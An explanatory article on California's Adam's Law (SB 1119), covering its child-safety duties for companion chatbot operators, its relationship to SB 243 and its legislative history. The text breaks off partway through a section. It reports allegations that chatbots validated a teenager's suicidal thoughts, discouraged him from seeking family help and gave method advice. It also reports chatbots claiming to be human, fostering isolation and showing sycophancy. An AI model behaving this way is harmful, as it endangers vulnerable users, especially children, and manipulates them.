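# Adam's Law (SB 1119): California's 2026 child safety rules for companion chatbots

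## Companion chatbots, the death of Adam Raine and the law in outline

Adam's Law is a California statute that sets child safety duties for companies whose chatbots can serve as companions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. It began as Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119) and is now sections 21810 to 21818 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot.

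The law protects children, meaning anyone under 18. Its duties fall on the "operator", the person or company that makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. An operator that lets children use its chatbot must evaluate the risks to them before it releases a new version, limit the time they spend with the chatbot unless a parent changes the limit, take reasonable measures against certain kinds of talk, and have a procedure for responding to a child who may be suicidal. Operators must also hire outside auditors, though this duty applies to smaller operators several years later. Public prosecutors can sue an operator that breaks the rules, and a child who has suffered harm can also sue, in narrower circumstances.

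### What a companion chatbot is

People use companion chatbots to talk over the day, confide, flirt, or carry on something like a friendship. In *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee described them as tools that "simulate human connection" by mimicking speech.

Most companion chatbots run on a large language model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the technology to legislators in *Companion chatbots* (2026). Developers feed the model incomplete passages of text. The model predicts the next fragment, and training adjusts its internal connections to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent prose on almost anything. Developers then tune it with feedback from human raters, which tends to produce sycophancy, a bias toward answers that flatter users and confirm what they already believe. This is a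 minor irritation for most people, but when someone is in distress, the chatbot can end up agreeing with their worst thoughts.

Operators add features that sustain a relationship, which fluency alone does not do. Memory is probably the most important of these features. A language model by itself starts each conversation from nothing, so the operator's software saves material from earlier conversations and supplies it in later ones. The chatbot can then ask on Tuesday about an exam the user was dreading on Monday. Adam's Law calls this feature "persistent conversational memory" and requires operators to switch it off for children by default, with some allowance for those aged 16 and 17.

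A persona gives users a particular character to return to. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi market chatbots as friends, romantic partners, mentors or therapists, often with a visual avatar, and users can usually customize the character's looks and personality. The chatbot calls itself "I" and uses emotional language. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to the major AI companies with a sample of complaints from parents, some of whom reported that chatbots talking to their children had claimed to be real humans and to feel abandoned. Some apps also message users first, through notifications that draw them back into a conversation.

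*Governing Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser et al., 2026), which the committee quoted, found that people often know, when they stop to reflect, that no person is there, yet still experience the exchange as meaningful. If so, telling users that a chatbot is an AI may do little to weaken their attachment, although such notices are among the oldest parts of California's rules. The paper also credits companion chatbots with benefits, including comfort during stress or loss and conversation without fear of judgment, but warns that relying on them may crowd out human relationships.

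The committee cited a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general in which roughly half of teenagers said they had used a companion chatbot, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. Those figures are now nearly two years old.

Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot depends on the definition. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary, in *Companion chatbots* (2026), described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and simulated relationships. ChatGPT would fall outside that description, since OpenAI markets it for all kinds of tasks. The legal definition is broader. Adam's Law takes its definition from SB 243, California's 2025 companion chatbot law, and it depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions.

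The privacy committee concluded that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can meet that test. Many of them write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. A student can use the same assistant for help with an essay and then to talk about a breakup. The committee also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT as a companion, comparing it to the AI in the film *Her* and announcing that it could "act like a friend".

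### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice about methods.

These are a plaintiff's allegations. The privacy committee took them from a newsletter's account of the complaint and marked them as alleged when it repeated them for legislators in July 2026. Press coverage of the law has sometimes dropped that qualification. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) stated as fact that Raine died after receiving tips from ChatGPT. *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026) reported more cautiously that he died after interacting with the chatbot, and attributed even that to State Senator Steve Padilla, one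 of the bill's authors. The lawsuit raises the question of how far the conversations contributed to his death.

His was one of several such cases before the Legislature. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of interactions with Character.AI chatbots. Her family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her isolation. A 17-year-old in Georgia who had confided in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts died in June 2025. The Raine and Peralta lawsuits both allege that a chatbot drew a child away from the people who could help, but the Raine case concerns ChatGPT, which millions of families think of as a homework tool. A law confined to apps sold as virtual friends would not have covered it.

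After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory and chat history, and be notified when its system detected acute distress. Adam's Law requires every covered operator to offer linked accounts and parental control over memory. When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the enacted text lets the operator either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line such as 988, the national suicide and crisis number. Some reports suggest a stricter rule; Lecher wrote that the operator must alert parents.

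### How a California bill becomes law

California's Legislature has two houses, the Senate and the Assembly. A bill starts in one house, where committees hold hearings and may amend it before the full house votes. The other house then repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The final text then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. After the governor signs, the Secretary of State files the act and gives it a chapter number in that year's statutes.

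The last steps of SB 1119 followed this pattern closely. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative tracker's page that reprints the enacted text, records that the Senate concurred in the Assembly's amendments by 39 votes to none on August 31, 2026. The bill reached Newsom on September 9. California Courts' *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026) gave September 30 as the deadline for his decision. He signed the bill on September 10, and it became Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026.

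Much of what the public can learn about the reasoning behind a California law comes from committee analyses. Before a hearing, the committee's staff write a public paper describing existing law, what the bill would change, the policy problem, and who supports or opposes the bill. The three papers titled *Companion chatbots* are analyses for hearings on April 21, June 16 and July 1, 2026.

Each analysis, however, describes the bill as it stood on a particular date, and legislators kept amending SB 1119 afterwards. The July paper describes a bill with annual audits, punitive damages and a 12-hour deadline for notifying parents. The enacted law requires audits every two years, does not mention punitive damages and requires notice to a parent "as soon as practicable". The analyses are good evidence of legislators' concerns, but only the enacted text determines what an operator must do.

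### The signing and the bills that came with it

Newsom signed SB 1119 together with 12 other bills on children's online safety. "Parents can't compete," he said at the press conference, referring to the engineering and algorithms behind social media. The most disputed bill bars social media companies from offering users under 16 "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged Newsom to veto it, arguing that it defined such features so broadly that it amounted to a social media ban for that age group. SB 1119 had wider support, including from OpenAI. Another bill, Xinhua reported, makes a social media platform with more than $100 million in annual revenue liable for statutory damages if it fails to exercise ordinary care and injures a child. The damages are either $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child,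 or three times the child's actual losses, whichever is greater. According to CalMatters, the package also includes a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, changes to the state's age-checking requirements and wider duties to act on child abuse material. Earlier that week, Newsom had signed two bills setting standards for independent AI auditors, one of which affects the audits under Adam's Law.

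### What the law requires and when

Most California acts take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, unless the text sets another date. Adam's Law sets other dates for most of its main duties, so its provisions take effect at different times.

| Section | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 22602 (amended) | SB 243's rules for users of all ages continue; its rules for users known to be minors end | January 1, 2027 |
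| 21811 | Determine each user's age, or give every user the protections meant for children | January 1, 2027 |
| 21812 | Assess risks before release; for children, provide a crisis response protocol, default limits, parental controls and restraints on chatbot behavior | July 1, 2027 |
| 21812.5 | After a crisis notification, or a known death or serious self-harm linked to the chatbot, notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years | July 1, 2027 |
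| 21813 | Restrict advertising to children and the sale or use of their data | July 1, 2027 |
| 21814 | Undergo an independent child safety audit, then another every two years | First audit by January 1, 2029 |
| 21815 | Attorney General opens a public complaint system | By January 1, 2028 |
| 21816 | Civil penalties, and lawsuits by harmed children | January 1, 2027 |

Some of the January 2027 entries will have little practical effect at first. Section 21811 requires operators to determine which users are children or treat every user as a child, but the protections that depend on this start six months later. Similarly, a child can sue only over violations of specified parts of section 21812, so no such claim can arise under the statute before July 1, 2027.

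An operator that first releases a companion chatbot after January 1, 2029 must have the audit done before the release. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audit until 2032. The chapter contains two versions of section 21814, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors, became law in time. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill received its chapter number on September 9, 2026, so the version written to work alongside it should apply once AB 1405 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both versions set the same deadline for the first audit.

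The staggered start also leaves a six-month gap. On January 1, 2027, the amendment to section 22602 removes three duties that SB 243 imposed on operators for users they know are minors: to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, to remind these users at least every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The replacement provisions start on July 1, and nothing in the enacted text keeps the old duties in force until then.

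## What SB 243 required and what Adam's Law replaced

SB 243 was California's first statute on companion chatbots. State Senator Steve Padilla wrote it, Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Governor's Office (2025) listed it among the new laws for 2026 as a safeguard for minors, but most of its duties cover users of every age, and those duties remain in force. Adam's Law replaces only the three duties specific to minors with a much longer list.

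### SB 243's duties toward all users

SB 243 requires an operator to tell users that its chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. The law does not explain how to apply this test, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) pointed out. Because users can sue, the law firm suggested that companies consider giving the notice even if they expect most people to realize they are talking to a machine.

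As enacted, SB 243 prohibits an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. Because the duty is to maintain the protocol, a single harmful answer is not automatically a violation, though it could be evidence that the protocol was inadequate.

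Operators must also tell users, wherever they use the service, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### The three duties toward known minors

Section 22602(c) applies to "a user that the operator knows is a minor". The operator must tell that user that the chatbot is an AI, even if no one would be misled. By default, it must also remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. It must also take reasonable measures against two kinds of sexual content: images or video of sexually explicit conduct, and statements that directly tell the minor to take part in it.

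In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier draft of SB 243 that would have given every user, regardless of age, an AI notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours afterwards. The enacted law limited the three-hour notice to users known to be minors and added a reminder to take a break.

SB 243 does not define "knows". If a 15-year-old registers as an adult and then asks for help with ninth-grade algebra, the operator's software might infer that the user is probably a child, but it is unclear whether that inference counts as knowledge. SB 300, a bill that Padilla amended in January 2026 to strengthen SB 243, would have specified "actual knowledge". The Senate Judiciary Committee described this as a change to the threshold, while the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a clarification. The California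 branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported SB 300, mistakenly believing that it set a nearly opposite standard, "constructive knowledge", which would cover operators that should have realized a user was a child.

The duty on sexual content was also narrow. It covered images and statements directly urging a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but apparently not other sexual role-play in text. SB 300 would have extended the duty beyond visual material and required operators to prevent such content, whatever measures they had taken. The technology trade association TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that a single failure could then make an operator liable despite good-faith efforts to comply.

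The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to none, but the bill went to the Assembly's inactive file on August 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). Adam's Law passed the next day. It deletes the clause that SB 300 would have tightened and keeps the more lenient "reasonable measures" standard for its own list of forbidden chatbot behavior.

### What is known about compliance in 2026

There is little public evidence of how operators complied with SB 243 in its first year. The protocols that operators publish do not show how their chatbots actually respond to people in distress.

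The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed safeguards at six companies in its July 2026 analysis of SB 1119. Character.AI had announced a ban on users under 18, for example, and Meta had introduced parental controls. These measures are weak evidence of compliance with SB 243. The committee presented them as responses to lawsuits and public concern, and the four announcements it dated all came between August and October 2025, before SB 243 took effect.

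TechNet told the committee that the industry was "still building compliance infrastructure" for SB 243. The three trade groups wrote in their joint letter on SB 300 that the law had not yet been "fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". Both statements come from opponents of further regulation, who had an interest in describing the law as too new to judge.

The annual reports, which begin on July 1, 2027, should provide the first systematic data. Each operator must state how many crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year, so the first reports should cover referrals made in 2026. Operators must also describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicide. The Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the reports on its website. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation",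 which the law firm ZwillGen takes as a sign that simple keyword filtering will not be enough.

The reports may contain only the items that SB 243 lists. Those items do not include the user's age, so the reports will not show how many referrals went to children. They also do not include the number of users or conversations. A high referral count could mean that many users were in distress, that the operator was good at detecting distress, or that the service was large.

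### What Adam's Law deletes and what takes its place

The amended section 22602, which GovBuddy reprints, contains only the suicide protocol and the AI notice for users who might be misled. Adam's Law does not change the rest of SB 243's chapter.

| Subject | SB 243 | After Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice, all users | Required if a reasonable person would be misled | Unchanged |
| Suicide and self-harm protocol, all users | Required before the chatbot may engage with users | Unchanged; a separate crisis response protocol for children begins July 1, 2027 |
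| Notice that chatbots may not suit some minors | Required | Unchanged |
| Annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Begins July 1, 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI notice, minors | Required for known minors | Deleted January 1, 2027; from July 1, a notice in language suited to children, repeated periodically during long interactions |
| Break reminder, minors | At least every three hours for known minors | Deleted January 1, 2027; from July 1, usage reminders with no set interval, and default time limits |
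| Sexual content, minors | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct urging, for known minors | Deleted January 1, 2027; from July 1, reasonable measures against obscene matter, sexual abuse material and simulated romantic interest |

The new rules are mostly stricter, but they drop the fixed three-hour interval between notices. This will make no difference to most children, because the default settings end a continuous session after one hour. But if a parent lifts that limit, the child will have a right only to "periodic" notices, with no maximum time between them.

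For sexual content, SB 243 used a federal definition of "sexually explicit conduct", which lists particular acts, real or simulated. Adam's Law instead uses the California Penal Code's definition of "obscene matter". Material is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. An explicit image that doesn't meet all three conditions falls outside the obscenity rule. But the definition also covers written descriptions, which SB 243 largely left unregulated, and the new rule against simulated romance covers much milder conversations.

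One part of SB 243 has no direct successor. The new list does not cover a chatbot that tells a child to engage in sexual conduct unless the chatbot also uses obscene language or shows romantic interest. An operator might still have to address that behavior as a risk it identifies before release.

### From known minors to every user

Under SB 243, an operator that did not know a user was a minor owed that user only the general duties, which gave it a legal reason not to ask users their ages. Adam's Law removes that reason by requiring the operator either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, contrast this requirement with many other state chatbot laws, which protect minors only if the operator knows or should know a user's age.

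Starting in 2027, under the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), operating systems and app stores will pass an age signal to apps. A developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. SB 243's three duties in section 22602(c), which apply when an operator knows a user is a minor, would then probably have protected many more children, but Adam's Law deletes them just as this system begins.

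The two approaches would still differ when no signal arrives, as can happen when a child opens a chatbot in a web browser. SB 243's three duties would not apply unless the operator learned the child's age another way. Adam's Law requires the operator to use a second method of age assurance or protect everyone.

### TechNet's objection that the laws overlap

The deletion was added after the Assembly privacy committee considered the bill on July 1, 2026. The version before the committee would have kept all of SB 243 in force and added the new duties. In its letter to the committee, TechNet called the result a set of "direct operational conflicts" and gave four examples. The committee suggested in its analysis that Padilla might wish to align the two laws. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records further amendments on August 17 and August 28, and the bill digests reproduced by CalMatters (2026)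 indicate that the August 17 amendments introduced the deletion. It was probably a response to the complaint about overlap, though the digests do not give a reason.

TechNet's first example was reminders, which SB 243 required every three hours and SB 1119 required "periodically". TechNet asked which standard governed, and the deletion settles that question. The general AI notice requirement remains, but a notice that satisfies the new rule for children should normally satisfy the older rule too.

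The deletion also resolves the conflict between "sexually explicit conduct" and "obscene matter", since only the obscenity standard now governs what a chatbot may produce for a child. SB 243's definition of sexually explicit conduct stays in the code, but it now only determines which video game bots are exempt.

SB 243 requires a crisis protocol that covers all users, including children, and Adam's Law requires another for children. TechNet objected, asking whether operators must maintain two parallel protocols, and the enacted text leaves this unresolved. Adam's Law expressly allows an operator to reuse a risk assessment or an audit prepared under another law if it is similar enough, but it has no such clause for crisis protocols. The problem looks manageable because the duties do not contradict each other. Both laws require a referral to a crisis service, and Adam's Law adds further steps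 when the threat is imminent. An operator could comply with both by writing one protocol with an additional part for children and publishing the details that SB 243 requires.

TechNet also objected to overlapping lawsuits. The Legislature removed punitive damages and limited the new right to sue. It also deleted three duties from SB 243, so no one can sue under that law over later breaches of them. But SB 243's right to sue survives, and remedies under both laws are cumulative. If an operator failed to refer a suicidal child to a crisis service, the family might be able to bring claims under both.

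TechNet also objected more broadly to the timing, arguing that there was no empirical record from which to judge whether SB 243 was working. The final text did not resolve this objection. The main duties of Adam's Law begin on July 1, 2027, the same day SB 243's reporting requirement starts, so the Legislature replaced part of the earlier law before that requirement had produced any data.

### The gap from January to July 2027

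When the Legislature removed the overlap, it also created a gap. The deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacements, in section 21812, do not start until July 1.

Two other provisions probably do not fill this gap. The first preserves duties that arise under other laws, but it cannot preserve section 22602(c), which will no longer be law. The second, section 21811, takes effect in January and requires an operator that does not determine users' ages to give all users the protections in section 21812(d). A lawyer could argue that those operators must therefore provide the child protections from January. The argument seems weak, because section 21812 will not yet be operative, and because operators that skipped age checks would owe the new duties six months before operators that carried them out.

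If a 14-year-old uses a chatbot in March 2027 on a phone that has sent the operator the user's age bracket, the operator must still maintain SB 243's suicide protocol and refer the child to a crisis service if the child expresses suicidal thoughts. It must also display the notice about suitability for minors, and disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled. But neither chatbot law will require it to remind the child to take a break after three hours, to disclose that the chatbot is an AI when that is already obvious, or to take measures against sexually explicit images.

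Other laws still apply, including the criminal law on child sexual abuse material, and families can bring ordinary product liability claims. The privacy committee noted that a Florida judge had allowed such a claim against Character.AI to proceed after the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. The case later settled.

The practical effect may be small, because operators should already have SB 243's reminders and filters in place and would gain little by removing them shortly before stricter duties begin. But keeping them will be voluntary for those six months.

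Eichen and Leong, lawyers at ZwillGen, describe the old provisions as repealed and give both start dates. It is unclear whether any official has taken a position on the gap between those dates. The Legislature could still restore the old duties through an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

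## How the bill passed the Legislature

Adam's Law grew out of a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) reported that the Legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots that September. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went much further than the other bill, SB 243.

### AB 1064 and the veto

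According to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, including encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence and taking part in sexually explicit exchanges. The Senate had already narrowed the bill to the most harmful behaviors and removed several provisions that opponents disliked, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025).

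Trade groups still wanted a veto. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) and other organizations wrote to Newsom on September 19, welcoming the amendments but calling the bill's definitions vague and its knowledge standards unreasonable. Critics also said the bill would have required chatbots to give factually accurate answers, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Companies and regulators would then have had to decide what counts as factual.

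Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He called the interactions AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely and that the state could not prepare them by keeping them away from it.

His concern probably came from the bill's standard. A language model's output is hard to predict, so few operators could have been confident that their chatbot was not foreseeably capable of giving a harmful answer. Excluding children would have been the safest way to comply. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures" against harmful conduct, so an operator can admit children without guaranteeing that every answer is safe.

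The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064, which in California means promoting a bill from outside the Legislature. The group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026, building on SB 243. Four days after the veto, Axios reported that it was still unclear what changes would satisfy him.

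### The ballot measure

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. California voters can enact a law directly if enough of them sign a petition to put it on the ballot. Legislators generally cannot amend such a law without voter approval unless the measure itself allows it, so any weakness in the wording could have lasted for years.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the measure covered age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement. A coalition of child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations criticized both the measure and the process behind it in a March 18, 2026 open letter titled *Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California*. Children Now, an advocacy group that later supported SB 1119, said the measure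 contained "numerous loopholes" and seriously limited enforcement.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the ballot measure effort so the Legislature could address the issue, but they did not abandon it completely at first. A mid-August analysis for Assembly members, which CalMatters reproduces, described the effort as paused and noted that the ballot committee remained open. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework and covered the same six subjects.

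### Two identical bills and the votes

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, 2026. The first version was a one-sentence placeholder declaring the Legislature's intent to pass legislation on chatbots and children's safety. Padilla added the rules on March 25, a week after the open letter.

Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried a second bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the two bills as identical, and AB 2023 passed the Assembly's privacy committee 13 to 2 (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026). AB 2023 was in the Senate by mid-June, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary. By August, all three legislators had become joint authors of SB 1119, and Assembly staff expected that bill to move forward rather than AB 2023.

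The official history reproduced by CalMatters gives these votes on SB 1119:

| Date in 2026 | Body | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee | 7–0 |
| April 21 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 |
| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6–0 |
| May 19 | Full Senate | 39–0 |
| June 16 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 10–1 |
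| July 1 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 12–2 |
| August 13 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 |
| August 31 | Full Assembly | 69–4 |
| August 31 | Full Senate, accepting the Assembly's amendments | 39–0 |

The official roll call for the final Assembly vote lists 69 members voting yes. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors, gives the vote as 64 to 4. It may have used an early tally, since Assembly members can add their votes after the initial count.

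Two of the bill's authors chaired two of the three Assembly committees that approved it. Bauer-Kahan led the privacy committee and Wicks led the appropriations committee. The bill also had some Republican support. LegiScan lists Assemblymember Kate Sanchez as the only Republican among its nine sponsors. Diane Dixon, who cast the only vote against it in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, voted for the final version.

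### What the amendments changed

Legislators amended the text of March 25 four times. The June 25 amendments mainly exempted chatbots that colleges provide exclusively for educational settings and employers provide exclusively to their staff. The other three sets changed the main duties:

| Subject | March 25 | April 28 | August 17 | August 28, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Every year | By July 1, 2027, then before each new or substantially modified chatbot | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
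| Independent audit | Every year, after the Attorney General adopts regulations | Unchanged | First by July 1, 2027, then every two years | First by January 1, 2029, then every two years |
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 24 hours, if the child faces a substantial risk of a covered harm | Within 12 hours | Within 12 hours, after conversations about suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable after a credible and imminent threat, or else direct access to a crisis line |
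| General duty to avoid unreasonable risk | None | None | Added | Removed |
| Punitive damages | For prosecutors and families | Unchanged | For families only | None |

The April amendments halved the time allowed for notifying parents and set civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. But they also let operators skip age checks if they gave every user the protections meant for children.

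The August amendments were much more extensive. Legislators made them on the Assembly floor after the last committee vote, so no committee voted on the final text. The Assembly made the last changes on August 28, three days before the final votes, after suspending the deadline for floor amendments. "We negotiated for months with stakeholders to get this right," Wicks said in a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

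The August 17 version of the bill added a general duty for operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor. A duty that broad could have made an operator liable for a danger that none of the detailed rules mentioned. The August 28 version removed the duty and named the law Adam's Law.

The August 17 version of the bill no longer let prosecutors seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The August 28 version eliminated these damages entirely by ending families' ability to seek them, and it also removed a clause that made each forbidden chatbot response a separate violation.

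Amendments changed what triggers the duty to notify parents, as well as the deadline. Under the August 17 version, an operator would have had to notify parents if it knew or should have known that the child's account had been used for conversations about suicide or self-harm. The enacted rule applies only when the operator itself determines that a threat is credible and imminent.

Some late changes made the bill stricter. Earlier versions blocked push notifications overnight and during school hours. The August 17 version turned them off at all hours by default. On August 28, legislators added claims of being "capable of emotion" to the list of things a chatbot should not tell a child.

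Even the last analysis for Assembly members, written for the August 28 version, includes outdated descriptions of the bill. It quotes both a supporter's letter about annual risk assessments and a cost estimate that assumes the Attorney General would write regulations and publish an annual report.

### Who supported the bill

The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists ten supporting organizations. Two are public education bodies, the Los Angeles Unified School District and the Alameda County Office of Education. Children Now, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction advocate for children or parents. The other five work mainly on technology policy: the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Encode AI, Project Liberty and Transparency Coalition.ai.

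The Senate's August 31 list includes three organizations that were not on the July list: the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, the Santa Clara County Office of Education and the Young People's Alliance. OpenAI, which endorsed the bill, is on neither list.

Both lists include only organizations whose positions legislative staff recorded. If a wider coalition of about 250 organizations backed the bill, the lists do not identify its organizers, members or requests.

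Supporters argued that parents alone could not protect children from chatbots. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy said strict default settings would help parents who "cannot realistically keep up" with every new control. It also warned that companies could use children's most intimate conversations to train models or sell advertising.

### What the trade associations wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The coalition objected to vague standards, costly procedures and excessive liability, according to a July summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

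The coalition won most of what it asked for on liability. It had objected that prosecutors could obtain punitive damages without showing that anyone was harmed, and that each missed "periodic" notice would count as a separate violation. By the end of August, the bill no longer included either provision.

The coalition also won changes on privacy and flattery. The earlier bill let operators use a child's personal information only where the bill expressly authorized it, but it authorized no such use, which the coalition called a blanket prohibition. The final text allows uses necessary for purposes such as providing the service or protecting users' safety. The coalition had also called the ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses subjective and asked for a list of specific conduct instead. Legislators provided a list, but it includes flattery "disproportionate to the context", which leaves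 much of the subjectivity in place.

The trade associations got a compromise on audits. The coalition considered audits expensive and ineffective, and wanted the Legislature rather than the Attorney General to define their role. TechNet noted that legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 after similar objections. It argued that outside audits would expose sensitive technical information without necessarily making chatbots safer than good internal testing. The Legislature kept the audits but made them less frequent, postponed the first deadline and dropped the Attorney General's rulemaking role. Operators will send the Attorney General a summary, and must provide the full report only if the office requests it for cause.

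The American Innovators Network, which represents startups and developers, said that annual assessments and audits would impose disproportionate costs on small companies. It also objected to the sycophancy rule on free speech grounds. The August 28 amendments added the temporary audit exemption for smaller operators. Its revenue limit is high enough to include many companies that are no longer startups. Small operators must still assess risks before each release.

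Legislators did not make some of the changes opponents requested. The Chamber's coalition said that "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child" was nearly impossible to define because children differ so much in age and resilience, but the enacted law keeps that test. TechNet objected to fixed time limits because the definition of a companion chatbot also covers general assistants that a 17-year-old might use for schoolwork. It argued that operators should set limits based on each product's risks. The law kept the limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, although parents can change them. TechNet had more success with its complaint about overlap with SB 243, as legislators deleted the older law's rules for known minors.

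On August 31, the Chamber, TechNet and the American Innovators Network were still on the Senate's opposition list, but the California Society of Certified Public Accountants was not. In July the society had wanted accountants to be exempt from the Attorney General's planned audit regulations, and the final bill contained no such regulations.

### Supporters who wanted a stronger bill

Other groups thought the bill did too little about emotional attachment. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective offered to support the bill if legislators borrowed from a New York bill that built on AB 1064. The privacy committee suggested that the bill's authors consider doing so.

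On August 17, legislators expanded the list of chatbot conduct that operators must try to prevent. They added expressions of romantic interest, claims of a special relationship with the child, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and expressions of emotional attachment to the child. They removed the last item on August 28. The final list does not prohibit simulated friendship itself, so a chatbot may act as a child's friend if it avoids the listed behaviors. That could be difficult for a product built around companionship.

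The Senate's final list includes Parent Collective as an opponent, alongside the trade associations. The list gives no reasons, but the group's earlier request suggests it found the bill too weak.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked for audits every two years instead of annually, and for the bill to protect users of all ages. Lawmakers agreed to the less frequent audits, so that change was not purely a concession to industry. They did not extend the protections to all ages, though an operator can choose to protect everyone instead of checking ages.

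The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to ban training AI models on children's conversations and giving users unpredictable rewards, which can keep them coming back. The enacted law does not specifically ban either practice. Its limits on the use of children's personal information could still restrict training, depending on whether an operator can show that the training is necessary to provide the service or keep users safe.

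## Which products and companies are covered

The definition that Adam's Law borrows from SB 243 is in section 22601 of the Business and Professions Code. But the two laws do not cover quite the same companies, because Adam's Law defines "operator" differently.

### The definition of a companion chatbot

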